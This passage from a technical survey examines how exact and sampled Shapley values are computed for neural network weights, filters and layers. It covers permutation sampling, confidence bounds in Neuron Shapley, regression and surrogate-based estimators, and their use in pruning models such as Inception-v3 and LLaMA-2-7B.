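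Exact Shapley values are easiest to compute when the payoff is additive, meaning that each player contributes a fixed amount regardless of who else is present. A player's marginal contributions are then all equal, so any one of them is its Shapley value. Computing every player's value takes one evaluation per player, plus one for the empty network. Ancona and colleagues (2019) point out that for a linear model with missing inputs set to zero, an input's leave-one-out effect and the input multiplied by its gradient both equal its exact Shapley value. The same holds for the weights of a single linear neuron.

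An additive output makes exact values easy to compute only if the payoff is the output itself. If the payoff is whether the answer is correct, the game becomes a voting game. Rozemberczki and Sarkar study ensembles of classifiers that label an example by averaging their probabilities and comparing the result with a cutoff. The average is additive, but when the payoff is correctness, each classifier casts a weighted vote, and computing exact values is infeasible for large ensembles. Similarly, Marzouk and colleagues find that computing exact values for an ensemble of decision trees takes polynomial time if the output is a weighted sum of the trees' outputs, but is NP-hard if the trees vote on a class.

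Players can also interact without making the problem hard. In the main example of Deng and Papadimitriou, the players are cities and the payoff is the income from the highways that connect them. A highway earns its income only if both of its cities are in the coalition, and the Shapley value gives half to each. Similarly, if an item of income requires k players, each of them gets 1/k of it. These items are the building blocks behind the uniqueness theorem, and a payoff may be a sum of up to 2^n − 1 of them. The Shapley value is easy to compute when there are few items, or when there is a shortcut for adding them up.

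A deep linear network has such a shortcut. Suppose that a network has L layers of weights, no biases (constants that neurons add to their sums) and no ReLU or other nonlinear function. Each neuron only adds up its weighted inputs, so the output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output:

f = the sum, over all paths, of (input at the start of the path) × (product of the L weights along it).

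If removal means setting a weight to zero, a path contributes only when all L of its weights are present. Each weight therefore gets 1/L of the path's product, and the Shapley value of a weight w is 1/L times the sum of the products of all paths through w.

There can be an enormous number of paths, but one gradient calculation adds them up. A path has exactly one weight from each layer, so w appears at most once in each product. The derivative ∂f/∂w is the sum of the products of the paths through w with w itself left out, and multiplying by w puts it back. Hence

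φ(w) = (1/L) × w × ∂f/∂w.

The weight-gradient product w × ∂f/∂w is also the exact leave-one-out effect here, because removing w deletes only the paths through it. The effects of all the weights sum to L times the output, since they count each path once for each of its L weights. Dividing each effect by L corrects for this and restores efficiency. One forward pass and one backward pass give the exact values of all the weights, however many there are.

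The term w1·w2 in the product example is a network of this kind with L = 2. The derivative with respect to w1 is w2 = 3, so the weight-gradient product is 2 × 3 = 6, and dividing by L gives 3. For w2, the product is 3 × 2 = 6, which also gives 3. Both results match the values from the six orders of arrival. The weight w3 is alone on its path, so its product of 1 must be divided by 1, not 2. In general, each path's contribution has to be divided by that path's length, so a single L is not enough for networks with biases or skip connections.

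The formula also fails if removal returns weights to their starting values instead of zero, or if a recurrent network uses the same weight several times along one path. It covers only payoffs proportional to the output, so quadratic payoffs, such as squared error, need their own closed forms. It also reveals little about the relative importance of layers. Every path has one weight in each layer, so the values of the weights in any layer sum to f/L, even if that layer does almost nothing.

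### What a ReLU unit changes

A ReLU unit is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. If every unit stayed on or off as it is in the complete network, the paths through the units that are on would form a linear network, and the formula would still hold. But removing a weight changes the sums that later units receive, which can switch some of them on or off. Switching a unit affects every path through it, including paths that do not contain the removed weight.

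The neuron f = ReLU(w1 + w2) with weights 3 and −2 is an example. In the complete network, the unit is on, its output is 1, and the weight-gradient products are 3 and −2. With L = 1, the formula would give these products as the Shapley values. But adding w2 first leaves the output at 0, because ReLU(−2) = 0, while adding it after w1 lowers the output from 3 to 1. The Shapley value of w2 is the average of 0 and −2, which is −1. The value of w1 is the average of 3 and 1, which is 2. The formula's values also sum to 1, but they are wrong for both weights.

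In the saturating example, even the sum is wrong. The ReLU unit is off in the complete network, so both gradients are zero and the formula gives each weight a value of zero instead of 1/2. All of the payoff comes from switching the unit off, and the gradient at the complete network doesn't reflect that change.

No polynomial-time algorithm can compute exact Shapley values for the parameters of every ReLU network unless every counting problem in #P can also be solved in polynomial time. Let s be a sum of positive whole-number weights and q a whole-number threshold. Two ReLU units can compute ReLU(s − q + 1) − ReLU(s − q), which is 1 if s is at least q and 0 otherwise. This is a weighted voting game, and computing the weights' exact Shapley values in such games is #P-hard.

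## Sampling orders and subsets

A Shapley value is an average over all orders of arrival, so it can be estimated from a random sample of orders. Mann and Shapley proposed an early version of this method for voting games, according to *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2013). Rozemberczki and colleagues credit Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009) with the method for cooperative games in general. Most people now call it permutation sampling.

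### One order at a time

For a network, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random order of the n players, with all n! orders equally likely.
2. Measure the payoff of the full network, v(N).
3. Remove the players one at a time in this order, and measure the payoff after each removal. The drop is the removed player's marginal contribution to the players that are still there.
4. Repeat this for m orders and average each player's m drops.

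Removing players in one order is the same as adding them in the reverse order, and the reverse of a uniformly random order is also uniformly random. The players left after i's removal are therefore distributed as in the definition of the Shapley value, so the expected drop is φ(i). The average of m drops has the same expectation, so the estimate is unbiased. The drops of different players within an order depend on each other, but this doesn't affect each drop's expectation.

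The estimates also satisfy efficiency for any number of sampled orders, because the drops in each order sum to v(N) − v(∅). Each order takes about n evaluations, rather than the 2n needed to measure the marginal contributions separately, because the payoff measured after one player is removed is also the payoff before the next is removed.

In the product example, f = w1·w2 + w3 with weights 2, 3 and 1, every order assigns 6 to whichever of w1 and w2 is removed first, 0 to the other, and 1 to w3. The estimate for w1 is therefore 6 times the share of sampled orders that remove w1 before w2. The value for w1 from a single random order has a standard deviation of 3, so the estimate after m orders has a standard error of 3/√m, which is 0.3 after 100 orders and 0.03 after 10,000. The estimate for w3 is exact after one order because removing w3 always lowers f by 1.

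### How many orders are enough

The standard error depends on how much a player's marginal contributions vary, which is unknown before sampling. Castro and colleagues derived their error bound from the central limit theorem. Maleki and colleagues object that this bound holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples, and instead use inequalities that hold for any number of samples.

Hoeffding's inequality needs only the width r of the range in which the marginal contributions lie. For an estimate from m orders,

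P( |estimate − φ(i)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 × exp(−2mε²/r²).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ r² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

If the payoff is accuracy, marginal contributions lie between −1 and 1, so r = 2. For an error of 0.001 and a failure probability of 0.05, the formula gives about 7.4 million orders.

This guarantee covers only one player. The same orders can be used to estimate every player's value, but if each of the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 has a 5% chance of a larger error, about 860 of the estimates could be expected to have one. All n estimates are accurate at once with at least 95% probability if each has a failure probability of at most δ/n, because the n probabilities then sum to at most δ. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) applies this argument to permutation sampling, replacing ln(2/δ) with ln(2n/δ). This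 raises the number of orders to about 27 million, which would take almost 15,000 years at 17,216 evaluations per order and one second per evaluation.

An error of 0.001 would still be far too large. Inception-v3 reached an accuracy of 74% in Ghorbani and Zou's experiments, so the mean value per filter is about 0.74/17,216, or 0.00004, and the error is 23 times that. Reducing the error to the size of the mean value would take about 540 times as many orders, or 15 billion. Any payoff with a fixed maximum has the same problem, because the values add up to a limited total and so shrink on average as players are added. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) finds that the error in estimating the exact values of I datasets must shrink faster than log(I)/I.

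Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic, though, because it allows for marginal contributions that are always at one end of their range or the other. If removing a filter never raises accuracy, all its marginal contributions lie between 0 and 1. Each is then at least as large as its square, so their variance is at most φ(i). For a filter of average value, 23,000 orders would reduce the standard error to the filter's value, and 2.3 million would reduce it to a tenth of that. These figures still assume the worst case, in which every marginal contribution is either 0 or 1.

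Sampling orders is impractical when the players are a billion individual weights. One order would take a billion evaluations, or 32 years at one second each, and would provide only one sample per weight. The weights' values would average less than 0.000000001, while accuracy on 25,000 test images can change only in steps of 0.00004. Better sampling can't avoid the need for about a billion evaluations, because even if the payoff were additive, the easiest case, finding a billion unrelated values would take about one evaluation per weight. Dividing the weights into a thousand groups reduces the time for one order to 17 minutes, but it gives values for the groups rather than for individual weights.

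### Spreading the samples evenly

Some of the sampling error comes from luck in the positions. A player should be in the first tenth of the removals in 10 out of 100 orders, but it may happen to be there 5 times or 15 times. Stratified sampling fixes the number of samples from each coalition size. Maleki and colleagues write the Shapley value as

φ(i) = (1/n) × the sum, over s from 0 to n − 1, of the average marginal contribution of i to coalitions of size s,

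and estimate each of the n averages separately.

The variance of a marginal contribution is the average variance within each coalition size plus the variance between the sizes' averages. Taking equally many samples from every size eliminates the second part. In the product example, the average marginal contribution of w1 is 0 at size 0, 3 at size 1 and 6 at size 2. Differences between these averages contribute 6 of the total variance of 9. The other 3 comes from size 1, where w1 adds 6 to {w2} and nothing to {w3}. Equal sampling therefore reduces the variance of the estimate from 9/m to 3/m. Sizes 0 and 2 have only one coalition each, so evaluating them once and drawing all further samples from size 1 reduces the variance to about 1/m. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) proves that with the best allocation of samples, stratified sampling never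 has a higher variance than permutation sampling.

That comparison counts samples, but for a network the number of evaluations matters. Keeping a separate average for every filter and subset size in Inception-v3 would require almost 300 million averages, and each sample would take two evaluations and inform only one filter. Rotating a random order achieves much of the same effect. Moving the first tenth of the order to the end, and repeating this until there are ten orders, puts every filter in each tenth exactly once, and each order still takes only n evaluations.

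*A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) stratifies by probability instead of coalition size. Let e(q) be player i's average marginal contribution when each of the other players is present with probability q. Guillermo Owen showed that the player's Shapley value is the integral of e(q) from q = 0 to q = 1. For w1 in the product example, e(q) = 6q, and the integral is 3. The algorithm uses this result by stepping through evenly spaced values of q and drawing two random coalitions at each. Okhrati and Lipani tested it on the input features of small neural networks. Its error was lower than that of permutation sampling on a dataset where they could compute exact values, and its variance was lower on a larger one.

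### Pairing each coalition with its opposite

Their improved version pairs each coalition with its complement, the set of players not in the coalition. The equivalent for permutation sampling is to pair each order with its reverse. In the product example, w1 precedes w2 in exactly one of the two orders, so averaging a single pair gives the exact values of 3, 3 and 1. The saturating example, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − w1 − w2) with weights 2 and 6, also needs only one pair.

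To see why this works, one can collect all the terms of φ(i) that contain the payoff of a given coalition S. Let s be its size and C(n, s) the number of coalitions of that size. As *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) writes out, v(S) has the coefficient

- 1 / [ s × C(n, s) ] if i is in S,
- −1 / [ (n − s) × C(n, s) ] if i is not in S.

The complement of S has n − s members and contains i exactly when S does not, so its payoff has the same coefficient with the opposite sign. The two payoffs therefore affect φ(i) only through their difference. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) writes the Shapley value as a sum of such differences and notes that some related scores have the same form.

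*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally why pairing helps. It splits any payoff into an even part, which is equal for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite signs for the two. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. Pairing each coalition with its complement removes the random variation that the even part adds to unpaired samples.

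Pairing doubles the number of evaluations per sample, so it is worthwhile only if it removes enough variation. *Adalina* (2026) derives a condition that the payoff must satisfy for pairing to reduce the error. A neuron with three equal weights that fires when at least two are present violates this condition. A weight contributes only when it is removed second, and the same weight is second in the reverse order, so the reverse order gives the same contributions as the original.

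Image classifiers like Inception-v3 probably also gain little from pairing coalitions with their complements or orders with their reverses. Ghorbani and Zou found that removing a random tenth of Inception-v3's filters destroys its accuracy. At least one coalition in each complementary pair lacks half or more of the filters, so at least half of the evaluations go to networks that are certain to fail. Reverse orders avoid this problem if one stops measuring once the network has failed, but they are then hardly better than new random orders.

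### Using every payoff for every player

Permutation sampling uses each payoff for only two players, although the coefficients above are nonzero for all n. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* also gives an estimator that uses each payoff for all n players. It draws m coalitions uniformly from the 2^n − 2 that are neither empty nor complete, multiplies each payoff by player i's coefficient for that coalition, and scales the sum by (2^n − 2)/m. Adding [v(N) − v(∅)]/n gives an unbiased estimate of φ(i) when v(∅) = 0. Each coalition's coefficients sum to zero across players, so the estimates preserve efficiency whichever coalitions are drawn.

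Estimates from a single sample can be far off, however. If the only sample in the product example is {w1, w2}, with a payoff of 6, the estimates are about 8.3, 8.3 and −9.7. They sum to 7, as they should, but the correct value for w3 is 1, because it adds exactly 1 to every coalition. Permutation sampling gets w3 right from the first ordering because it subtracts the payoffs of two coalitions that differ only by w3.

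*Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2024) introduces SVARM, a more refined method of this kind. It treats φ(i) as the weighted average payoff of coalitions that contain i minus the weighted average payoff of those that don't. Each sampled coalition updates one of these averages for many players at once. A stratified version keeps separate averages for each coalition size and updates every player's estimate with every evaluation. With T evaluations, its variance is on the order of log(n)/T once T is large enough, while the usual bound for permutation sampling is on the order of n/T.

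Comparing these bounds is misleading for large networks because both omit a factor for how much the sampled quantity varies. SVARM samples the payoff, which may differ by several percentage points between coalitions of the same size. Permutation sampling uses the marginal contribution, which is usually tiny. If removals never raise accuracy, the variance of the marginal contribution is at most φ(i), which averages less than 1/n. Multiplying this average by n/T gives less than 1/T, so permutation sampling's disadvantage disappears for an average player.

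Tests comparing SVARM with permutation sampling give mixed results. Kolpaczki and colleagues found that stratified SVARM was clearly more accurate than permutation sampling on artificial games and also did well on explanation tasks with 14 players. Stratified SVARM needs two averages for every player and subset size, which would be almost 600 million numbers for Inception-v3. Fumagalli and colleagues compared many methods at about 100 evaluations per player. SVARM had a lower error than permutation sampling in two of the three games with 14 to 16 players, but its mean squared error was 5 to 32 times higher in all five games with 30 to 101 players. The players in these tests were not parts of networks, so the results are only indirect evidence, but they favour permutation sampling over SVARM as n grows. Methods that fit a predictor to the sampled payoffs had most of the lowest errors in Fumagalli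 and colleagues' benchmark.

### Neuron Shapley's algorithm

*ShaplEIG* (2026) points out that stratification, pairing and similar techniques still use a sampling distribution chosen in advance, so they don't adapt to the payoffs observed during sampling. Ghorbani and Zou had already used an adaptive method in *Neuron Shapley*. They wanted to find the k = 100 most valuable filters and didn't need precise values for the others. Their algorithm adds two shortcuts to permutation sampling.

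Its inputs are the filters, the payoff, k, an error tolerance ε of 0.0001, a failure probability δ and an accuracy threshold below which the network counts as dead. It then works as follows:

1. Set all estimated values and variances to zero, and put every filter on the list of filters to sample.
2. Draw a random order of all the filters and measure the accuracy of the full network.
3. Go through the order and remove the filters one by one. If the accuracy is already below the threshold, record a drop of zero for the next filter without running the network. Otherwise, measure the accuracy without that filter and record the drop.
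4. Update the running average and variance of the drops for each filter sampled.
5. Calculate a lower and an upper confidence bound for its value.
6. Keep a filter on the list only if the k-th largest estimate lies between its two bounds, after moving both inward by ε.
7. Return to step 2 until the list is empty.

To remove a filter, Ghorbani and Zou fix its output at its mean over a set of validation images, so the next layer still receives a signal of the usual average size. They measure accuracy on a random batch of 128 images, drawing a new batch for each order. Because Shapley values are linear in the accuracy measure, averaging over batches gives the right values for the whole set of 25,000 images, though with extra noise.

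**Truncation.** Step 3 skips the rest of each order once the network breaks down, which happens early. Inception-v3 breaks down after losing about 10% of its filters. SqueezeNet, a smaller network that Ghorbani and Zou trained to classify faces by gender, breaks down after losing about 20% of its 2,976 filters. Truncation reduces the computation by close to a factor of ten.

Truncation also underestimates parts that continue to work when the others have failed, and sampling more orders can't remove this bias. Suppose the algorithm stops when the output of the product example falls below 2. Removing w1 or w2 first lowers the output from 7 to 1, so the algorithm stops and records the drop for w3 as 0 instead of 1. It measures w3 only in the third of orders in which w3 goes first, so the estimate for w3 approaches 1/3 instead of 1, while those for w1 and w2 still approach 3.

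For Inception-v3, the paper gives the threshold as 20% accuracy in one place and 10% in another. With a threshold of 20%, up to 20 of the 74 percentage points can go unassigned in each order, so the values no longer sum to the full payoff. Noise from using a batch of only 128 images can also make a network with 24% accuracy appear to be below 20%. The effect on the top filters is probably small, because they cause their largest drops while the network still works.

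**Confidence bounds.** Step 5 uses the empirical Bernstein inequality, which takes account of how much the drops have actually varied. After t samples of a filter, the distance between its average drop and its true value is at most

√[ 2 × ln(2/δ) × variance / t ] + (7R/3) × ln(2/δ) / (t − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the width of the range of possible drops, which Ghorbani and Zou set to 1 because no removal can change accuracy by more than 100%. Since changes can go in either direction, the width is really 2.

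The second term dominates when a filter's drops vary little. With δ = 0.05 and R = 1, it is about 8.6/t, so reducing it to the tolerance of 0.0001 takes about 86,000 samples, even for a filter that never changes the accuracy.

**Sampling near the boundary.** Step 6 comes from research on multi-armed bandits, which studies how to divide a limited number of trials among options with unknown average rewards. A filter whose value is clearly above or below the k-th largest can leave the list early. If its value is 0.001 away from the k-th largest, the bound only has to shrink to 0.0011, which takes about 7,800 samples when the drops vary little. Filters closer to the boundary stay on the list much longer.

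These calculations match what Ghorbani and Zou observed on SqueezeNet. Ordinary permutation sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples per filter, while the adaptive method needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters and 8.7% as many samples on average. The reduction in evaluations may be smaller, because when the list contains only a few scattered filters, each sample needs a measurement before and after the removal, while neighbouring filters in a full order share measurements.

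The two methods' estimates agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.988 and an R² of 0.975 (the share of the variation in one set of values that the other accounts for). Ghorbani and Zou conclude that the confidence bounds are too cautious and that far fewer samples are enough in practice. Nobody can compute the exact values of 2,976 filters, so the comparison is between two sampling estimates. It shows that the adaptive rule changes the result little, but it can't reveal an error that both methods share.

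The guarantee is also weaker than it looks because the failure probability δ applies to one filter at one moment. The algorithm checks thousands of filters after every order, so it has many chances to drop one wrongly. It also compares each filter with the k-th largest *estimate*, which is uncertain too.

On Inception-v3, the run took 21 hours on a cluster of 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou report that it used 3,000 orders, with fewer than 1,500 filters removed in most of them before truncation. That makes about 4.5 million evaluations, although the paper prints 45 million. The 3,000 orders are a tiny fraction of the 27 million complete orders that Hoeffding's inequality requires, and they are also too few for the algorithm's own stopping rule. The filter in 100th place is always at the boundary, so the algorithm keeps sampling it until its confidence bound shrinks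 to the tolerance. Even with δ = 0.1, the value the paper's appendix gives for this network, that takes about 70,000 samples. The run must have ended for some other reason, so the confidence bounds do not guarantee its list of the top 100.

### Low values and close ranks

A few filters in Inception-v3 are so important that 3,000 orders are plenty to find them, as removing the top ones later confirmed. Estimates for the other filters are less reliable. Because each order is truncated after at most 1,500 removals, a typical filter is measured in only about 260 of the 3,000 orders. Accuracy on a batch of 128 images can also change only in steps of 0.0078, about 180 times the mean value. A filter of average value would account for a net loss of about 17 correct answers over the run's 384,000 image tests. Random variation in such a small count produces an error of about a quarter, and more if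 removing the filter corrects some answers while spoiling others. The adaptive rule is designed to stop sampling low-valued filters first, which makes their estimates even less reliable.

The tolerance of 0.0001 is more than twice the mean value in Inception-v3. This is not a problem for finding the top 100 filters, but pruning requires finding the lowest-valued ones. The algorithm could search for those by moving the boundary, but it would then have to separate thousands of filters with almost identical values.

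How easily two players swap places depends on three numbers. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, base their error bound on the gap between the two values, the standard deviation σ of the difference between their sampled contributions, and the number of rounds m. The probability of ranking the two in the wrong order is approximately

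Φ( −√m × gap / σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that σ is 0.01 and one filter is worth 0.00004 more than another, roughly the mean value in Inception-v3. After 3,000 orders, the wrong one comes out ahead in 41% of runs. Reducing this to 5% takes about 170,000 orders. If the gap is 0.002, on the other hand, 3,000 orders practically never give the wrong ranking.

The random seed, the number that sets which orders the computer draws, therefore determines much of the ranking among low-valued players. Players with equal values are an extreme case. In the product example, w1 and w2 both have a value of 3, but their estimates always sum to 6, so if one is too high, the other is too low by the same amount. After an odd number of orders, the estimates can't be equal, and the seed alone determines which weight appears more important.

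By the same formula, rankings can improve even if the value estimates do not. If two players' errors tend to go in the same direction, they partly cancel in the comparison and σ falls. The 2025 paper's method draws one random coalition per round and measures every player's marginal contribution to it, leaving out the player itself if it is a member. This takes n + 1 evaluations, about as many as one order. In the saturating example, permutation sampling always gives one weight a contribution of 1 and the other 0, so the difference has a variance of 1. With a shared coalition, both weights get 1 when the coalition is empty and 0 when it contains both, and the variance falls to 1/3. However, the estimates from a single round no longer sum to v(N) − v(∅). In the paper's experiments, the methods that estimated all values best were not always the best at finding the top k.

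For a network, the most direct check is to repeat the whole estimation with several seeds and compare the rankings. Players that regularly swap ranks should count as tied, however precisely their scores are reported. Agreement between seeds doesn't rule out truncation bias, since every run skips the same kinds of coalitions. To detect this bias, one has to lower the truncation threshold and see whether the ranking changes.

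## Predicting the payoff of untested subsets

Permutation sampling uses only measured payoffs. One can also use a sample of tested coalitions to fit a predictor g, a formula or small model that estimates v(S) for untested coalitions. Its input is a mask, a list of n ones and zeros with a 1 for each player in S. Running a large network on test data may take seconds, while evaluating g may take only microseconds, so one can compute Shapley values from g using as many coalitions as needed.

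Shapley values computed from a predicted payoff g are exact only for g. Because Shapley values are linear in the payoff, the error in a player's value is that player's Shapley value in a game with payoff v(S) − g(S), where v is the true payoff. A predictor that is wrong about many coalitions can therefore still give the right values if its errors cancel when each player's marginal contributions are averaged. Small errors can also change the values a lot. With 32 players and a payoff between 0 and 1, the average value is at most about 0.03, so a prediction error of 0.03 that occurs only when a certain player is present could double that player's value or reduce it to zero.

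### The weighted least-squares fit

The simplest predictor assigns each player a number and adds up the numbers of the players in the coalition:

g(S) = v(∅) + the sum of φ(j) over all players j in S.

This predictor has no interactions, so its Shapley values are the numbers φ(j) themselves. With suitable weights, they are also the exact Shapley values of v, a result that Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024), in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, take from work by Charnes and colleagues published in 1988. The numbers must minimise

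the sum, over all S except ∅ and N, of k(s) × [ v(S) − g(S) ]²,

while summing to v(N) − v(∅). The weight of a coalition with s members is

k(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ].

KernelSHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced for input features, solves this problem with a sample of coalitions.

In the product example, f = w1·w2 + w3 with weights 2, 3 and 1, all six coalitions in the sum have the same weight of 1/3, and the best fit is 3, 3 and 1. This fit predicts payoffs poorly, giving 3 for w1 alone, where the actual payoff is 0, and 4 for w1 and w3 together, where it is 1. But the weights k(s) guarantee that the errors have Shapley values of zero.

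That guarantee requires all the coalitions, or a sample that represents them well. Adamczewski and colleagues mention that each player can be included in a mask with probability 1/2. With 40 players, masks with fewer than 8 or more than 32 players carry about two thirds of the total weight, yet a sample of 5,000 masks drawn this way usually contains none of them. The few masks of moderately unusual size then dominate the fit, since one mask with 10 players counts as much as 217 masks with 20. This may be one source of the numerical instability they report for regression. It is better to draw the size s with probability proportional to 1/[s(n − s)] and then draw a random coalition of that size. All masks can then have equal weight.

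### Fitting at a single ablation rate

Suppose each player is present independently with probability q, and the regression counts all masks equally instead of weighting them by k(s). With enough masks, the coefficient of player i is the average payoff with i minus the average payoff without it. This is i's average marginal contribution at that q, which generally differs from its Shapley value. For the network f = w1·w2·w3 with all parameters equal to 1, each coefficient is q², because a parameter matters only if the other two are present. The coefficient is therefore 1/4 for uniformly drawn masks (q = 1/2) and 0.81 for masks that remove a tenth of the parameters on average (q = 0.9), while the Shapley value is 1/3.

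By Owen's formula, the Shapley value is the integral of this average over q, so no single rate gives it in general. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), a paper on payoffs built from products, computes the integral with Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which combines results from a few values of q and is exact for polynomials. Two values are enough for the three-weight network, where the coefficients at q = 0.21 and q = 0.79 average to 1/3. The drawback for a real network is that this method needs measurements with most of the parts missing.

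Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) deliberately use a single removal rate in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. Their method, COAR, estimates how a prediction changes when a small share of the network's components is missing. It sets the weights of a random 5% or 10% of the components to zero, measures the correct class's margin over the other classes on one image, and fits an unweighted linear regression with an intercept. Each image has its own set of component scores.

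| Network | Components | Share removed | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on small images (CIFAR-10) | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision Transformer on ImageNet photographs | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

For the Vision Transformer, that is only 2.4 masks per component. The same number of evaluations would cover fewer than three orderings of the components in permutation sampling.

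Shah and colleagues tested the scores by correlating predicted and measured margins on new masks. COAR had a higher average correlation than leave-one-out effects, weight-gradient products and two other gradient methods on all three networks, including at removal rates other than the one used for fitting. This is good evidence that a sum of separate scores can predict the effect of removing components together, at least at the rates they tested.

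This test can't detect one ambiguity in the scores. Every mask in a fit removes the same number of components, so adding a constant to every score and lowering the intercept to match leaves all predictions unchanged. If we remove one weight at a time from the product example, scores of 6, 6 and 1 fit perfectly, but so do 5, 5 and 0. The data determine only that w1 and w2 each score 5 more than w3, whereas their Shapley values are each 2 more than w3's. COAR scores are therefore suitable for choosing a few components to remove, but they don't divide the network's performance among its components.

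### Three approximations on two small layers

Adamczewski and colleagues compared regression with permutation sampling and partial Shapley values for pruning image classifiers. Partial Shapley values average marginal contributions only over coalitions that lack very few players. With one player missing, this is the leave-one-out effect, and they also tried up to three missing players. They note that one could also include very small coalitions, since there are equally few of them.

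The rankings were tested on two layers of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, one with 10 filters and the other with 20. Measuring every possible set of one to five filters gave the best set of each size to keep and the best to remove. Each ranking was then scored by its overlap with these sets, where 1 is a perfect match. "Best ranking" is the highest score any single ranking could reach, which may be below 1 because the best sets of different sizes may not fit into one order.

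| Method | Keep, of 10 | Keep, of 20 | Remove, of 10 | Remove, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Up to three missing | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Regression | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.69 | – | 0.94 | – |
| Best ranking | 0.87 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

Adamczewski and colleagues conclude that exact Shapley values give the best practical ranking. In the smaller layer, exact values were best for choosing which filters to remove, but leave-one-out effects were slightly better for choosing which to keep. In the layer of 20, regression was better than leave-one-out for choosing which filters to keep but no better for choosing which to remove, the decision that matters in pruning. Two layers are too few to rank the methods, and overlap with the best sets doesn't measure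 the error in the values. The larger experiments don't establish a ranking either, because the researchers retrained the pruned networks and reported whichever approximation did best.

### A small network that predicts a large one

Language models have few enough layers to allow a more flexible predictor. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) treats the 32 layers of LLaMA-2-7B as players. The payoff is the full model's perplexity divided by the pruned model's. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better, and the payoff is near 1 when removing layers barely raises perplexity.

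1. They draw 8,000 masks, split evenly among those that keep 30, 27, 24, 21 and 18 layers, and measure each payoff on ten short passages from books.
2. They train a surrogate, a network with 32 inputs, one hidden layer of 64 units and a single output, to predict the payoff from the mask.
3. They draw 80,000 masks of the same five sizes. For each mask and each layer, the surrogate predicts the payoff with and without that layer, and the average difference is the layer's score.
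4. They remove the layers with the lowest scores.

The measurements took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the surrogate's predictions took another 15. Ding and colleagues estimate in one place that measuring all the differences directly would take 160 hours, and in another that it would take 320. But nobody would need that many measurements. The original 8,000 evaluations would be enough for 250 complete orders of permutation sampling, an option that Ding and colleagues leave out of their comparison of computing times.

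The scores aren't quite Shapley values either. Shapley's formula gives equal weight to every coalition size from 0 to 31 other layers, while these averages cover only some of the sizes from 17 to 30. The surrogate could not fill in the missing sizes. On new masks of the sizes used in training, its R², the share of variation in payoffs it explained, was about 0.94. When three of the five test sizes were 16, 14 and 12 layers, R² fell to 0.25. Part of this fall may be because badly damaged models have similar payoffs, which leaves little variation to explain. Payoffs also depend strongly on how many layers remain, so even a predictor that only counted layers might have a high R² on the training sizes. The scores depend on differences between predictions, and R² doesn't measure the accuracy of those differences.

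A fitted surrogate also tends to smooth away rare joint effects. Suppose a model fails only when five particular layers are all missing. About 20 of the 8,000 masks would lack all five, and 16 of these would lack 14 layers in total, so the failure would be hard to distinguish from the general damage of removing many layers. The surrogate would probably attribute a small part of the failure to each of the five layers or miss it.

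The pruning results are better than these reservations suggest. The table gives perplexity on the WikiText2 test set for LLaMA-2-7B pruned without retraining. SLEB removes one layer at a time and recalculates its scores after each removal. ShortGPT scores a layer by how much it changes its input, and Shortened-LLaMA scores it by how much perplexity rises when only that layer is removed.

| Layers removed | Surrogate scores | SLEB | ShortGPT | Shortened-LLaMA |
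|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 6 | 18.9 | 19.5 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| 9 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| 12 | 38.1 | 58.1 | 158.0 | 304.5 |

The surrogate method has a large advantage over scoring layers in isolation, but its advantage over SLEB, which also accounts for earlier removals, is much less certain. With 12 layers removed from Meta-LLaMA-3-8B, SLEB had a perplexity of 127 on one text and the surrogate method 305, although the surrogate method did better on two others. The figure of 38.1 is also the best of several that Ding and colleagues obtained for the same model with different settings. It was 54.6 with 5,000 masks instead of 8,000, 43.9 with 15,000 masks, and 61.9 with 100 book passages instead of ten, which is worse than SLEB. On question-answering and similar tasks, the surrogate method's average score after removing 12 layers was 0.395, compared with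 0.391 for ShortGPT and 0.619 for the full model.

The sizes of the masks mattered more than their number. When Ding and colleagues drew masks with no control over size, which would mostly keep about half the layers, perplexity after 12 removals rose from 38.1 to 115.6. Masks that kept 30, 16, 14, 12 and 10 layers gave 74.4. For pruning, it seems best to measure networks like the one that will remain, even though this moves the scores further from Shapley values.

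### Lowering precision instead of deleting layers

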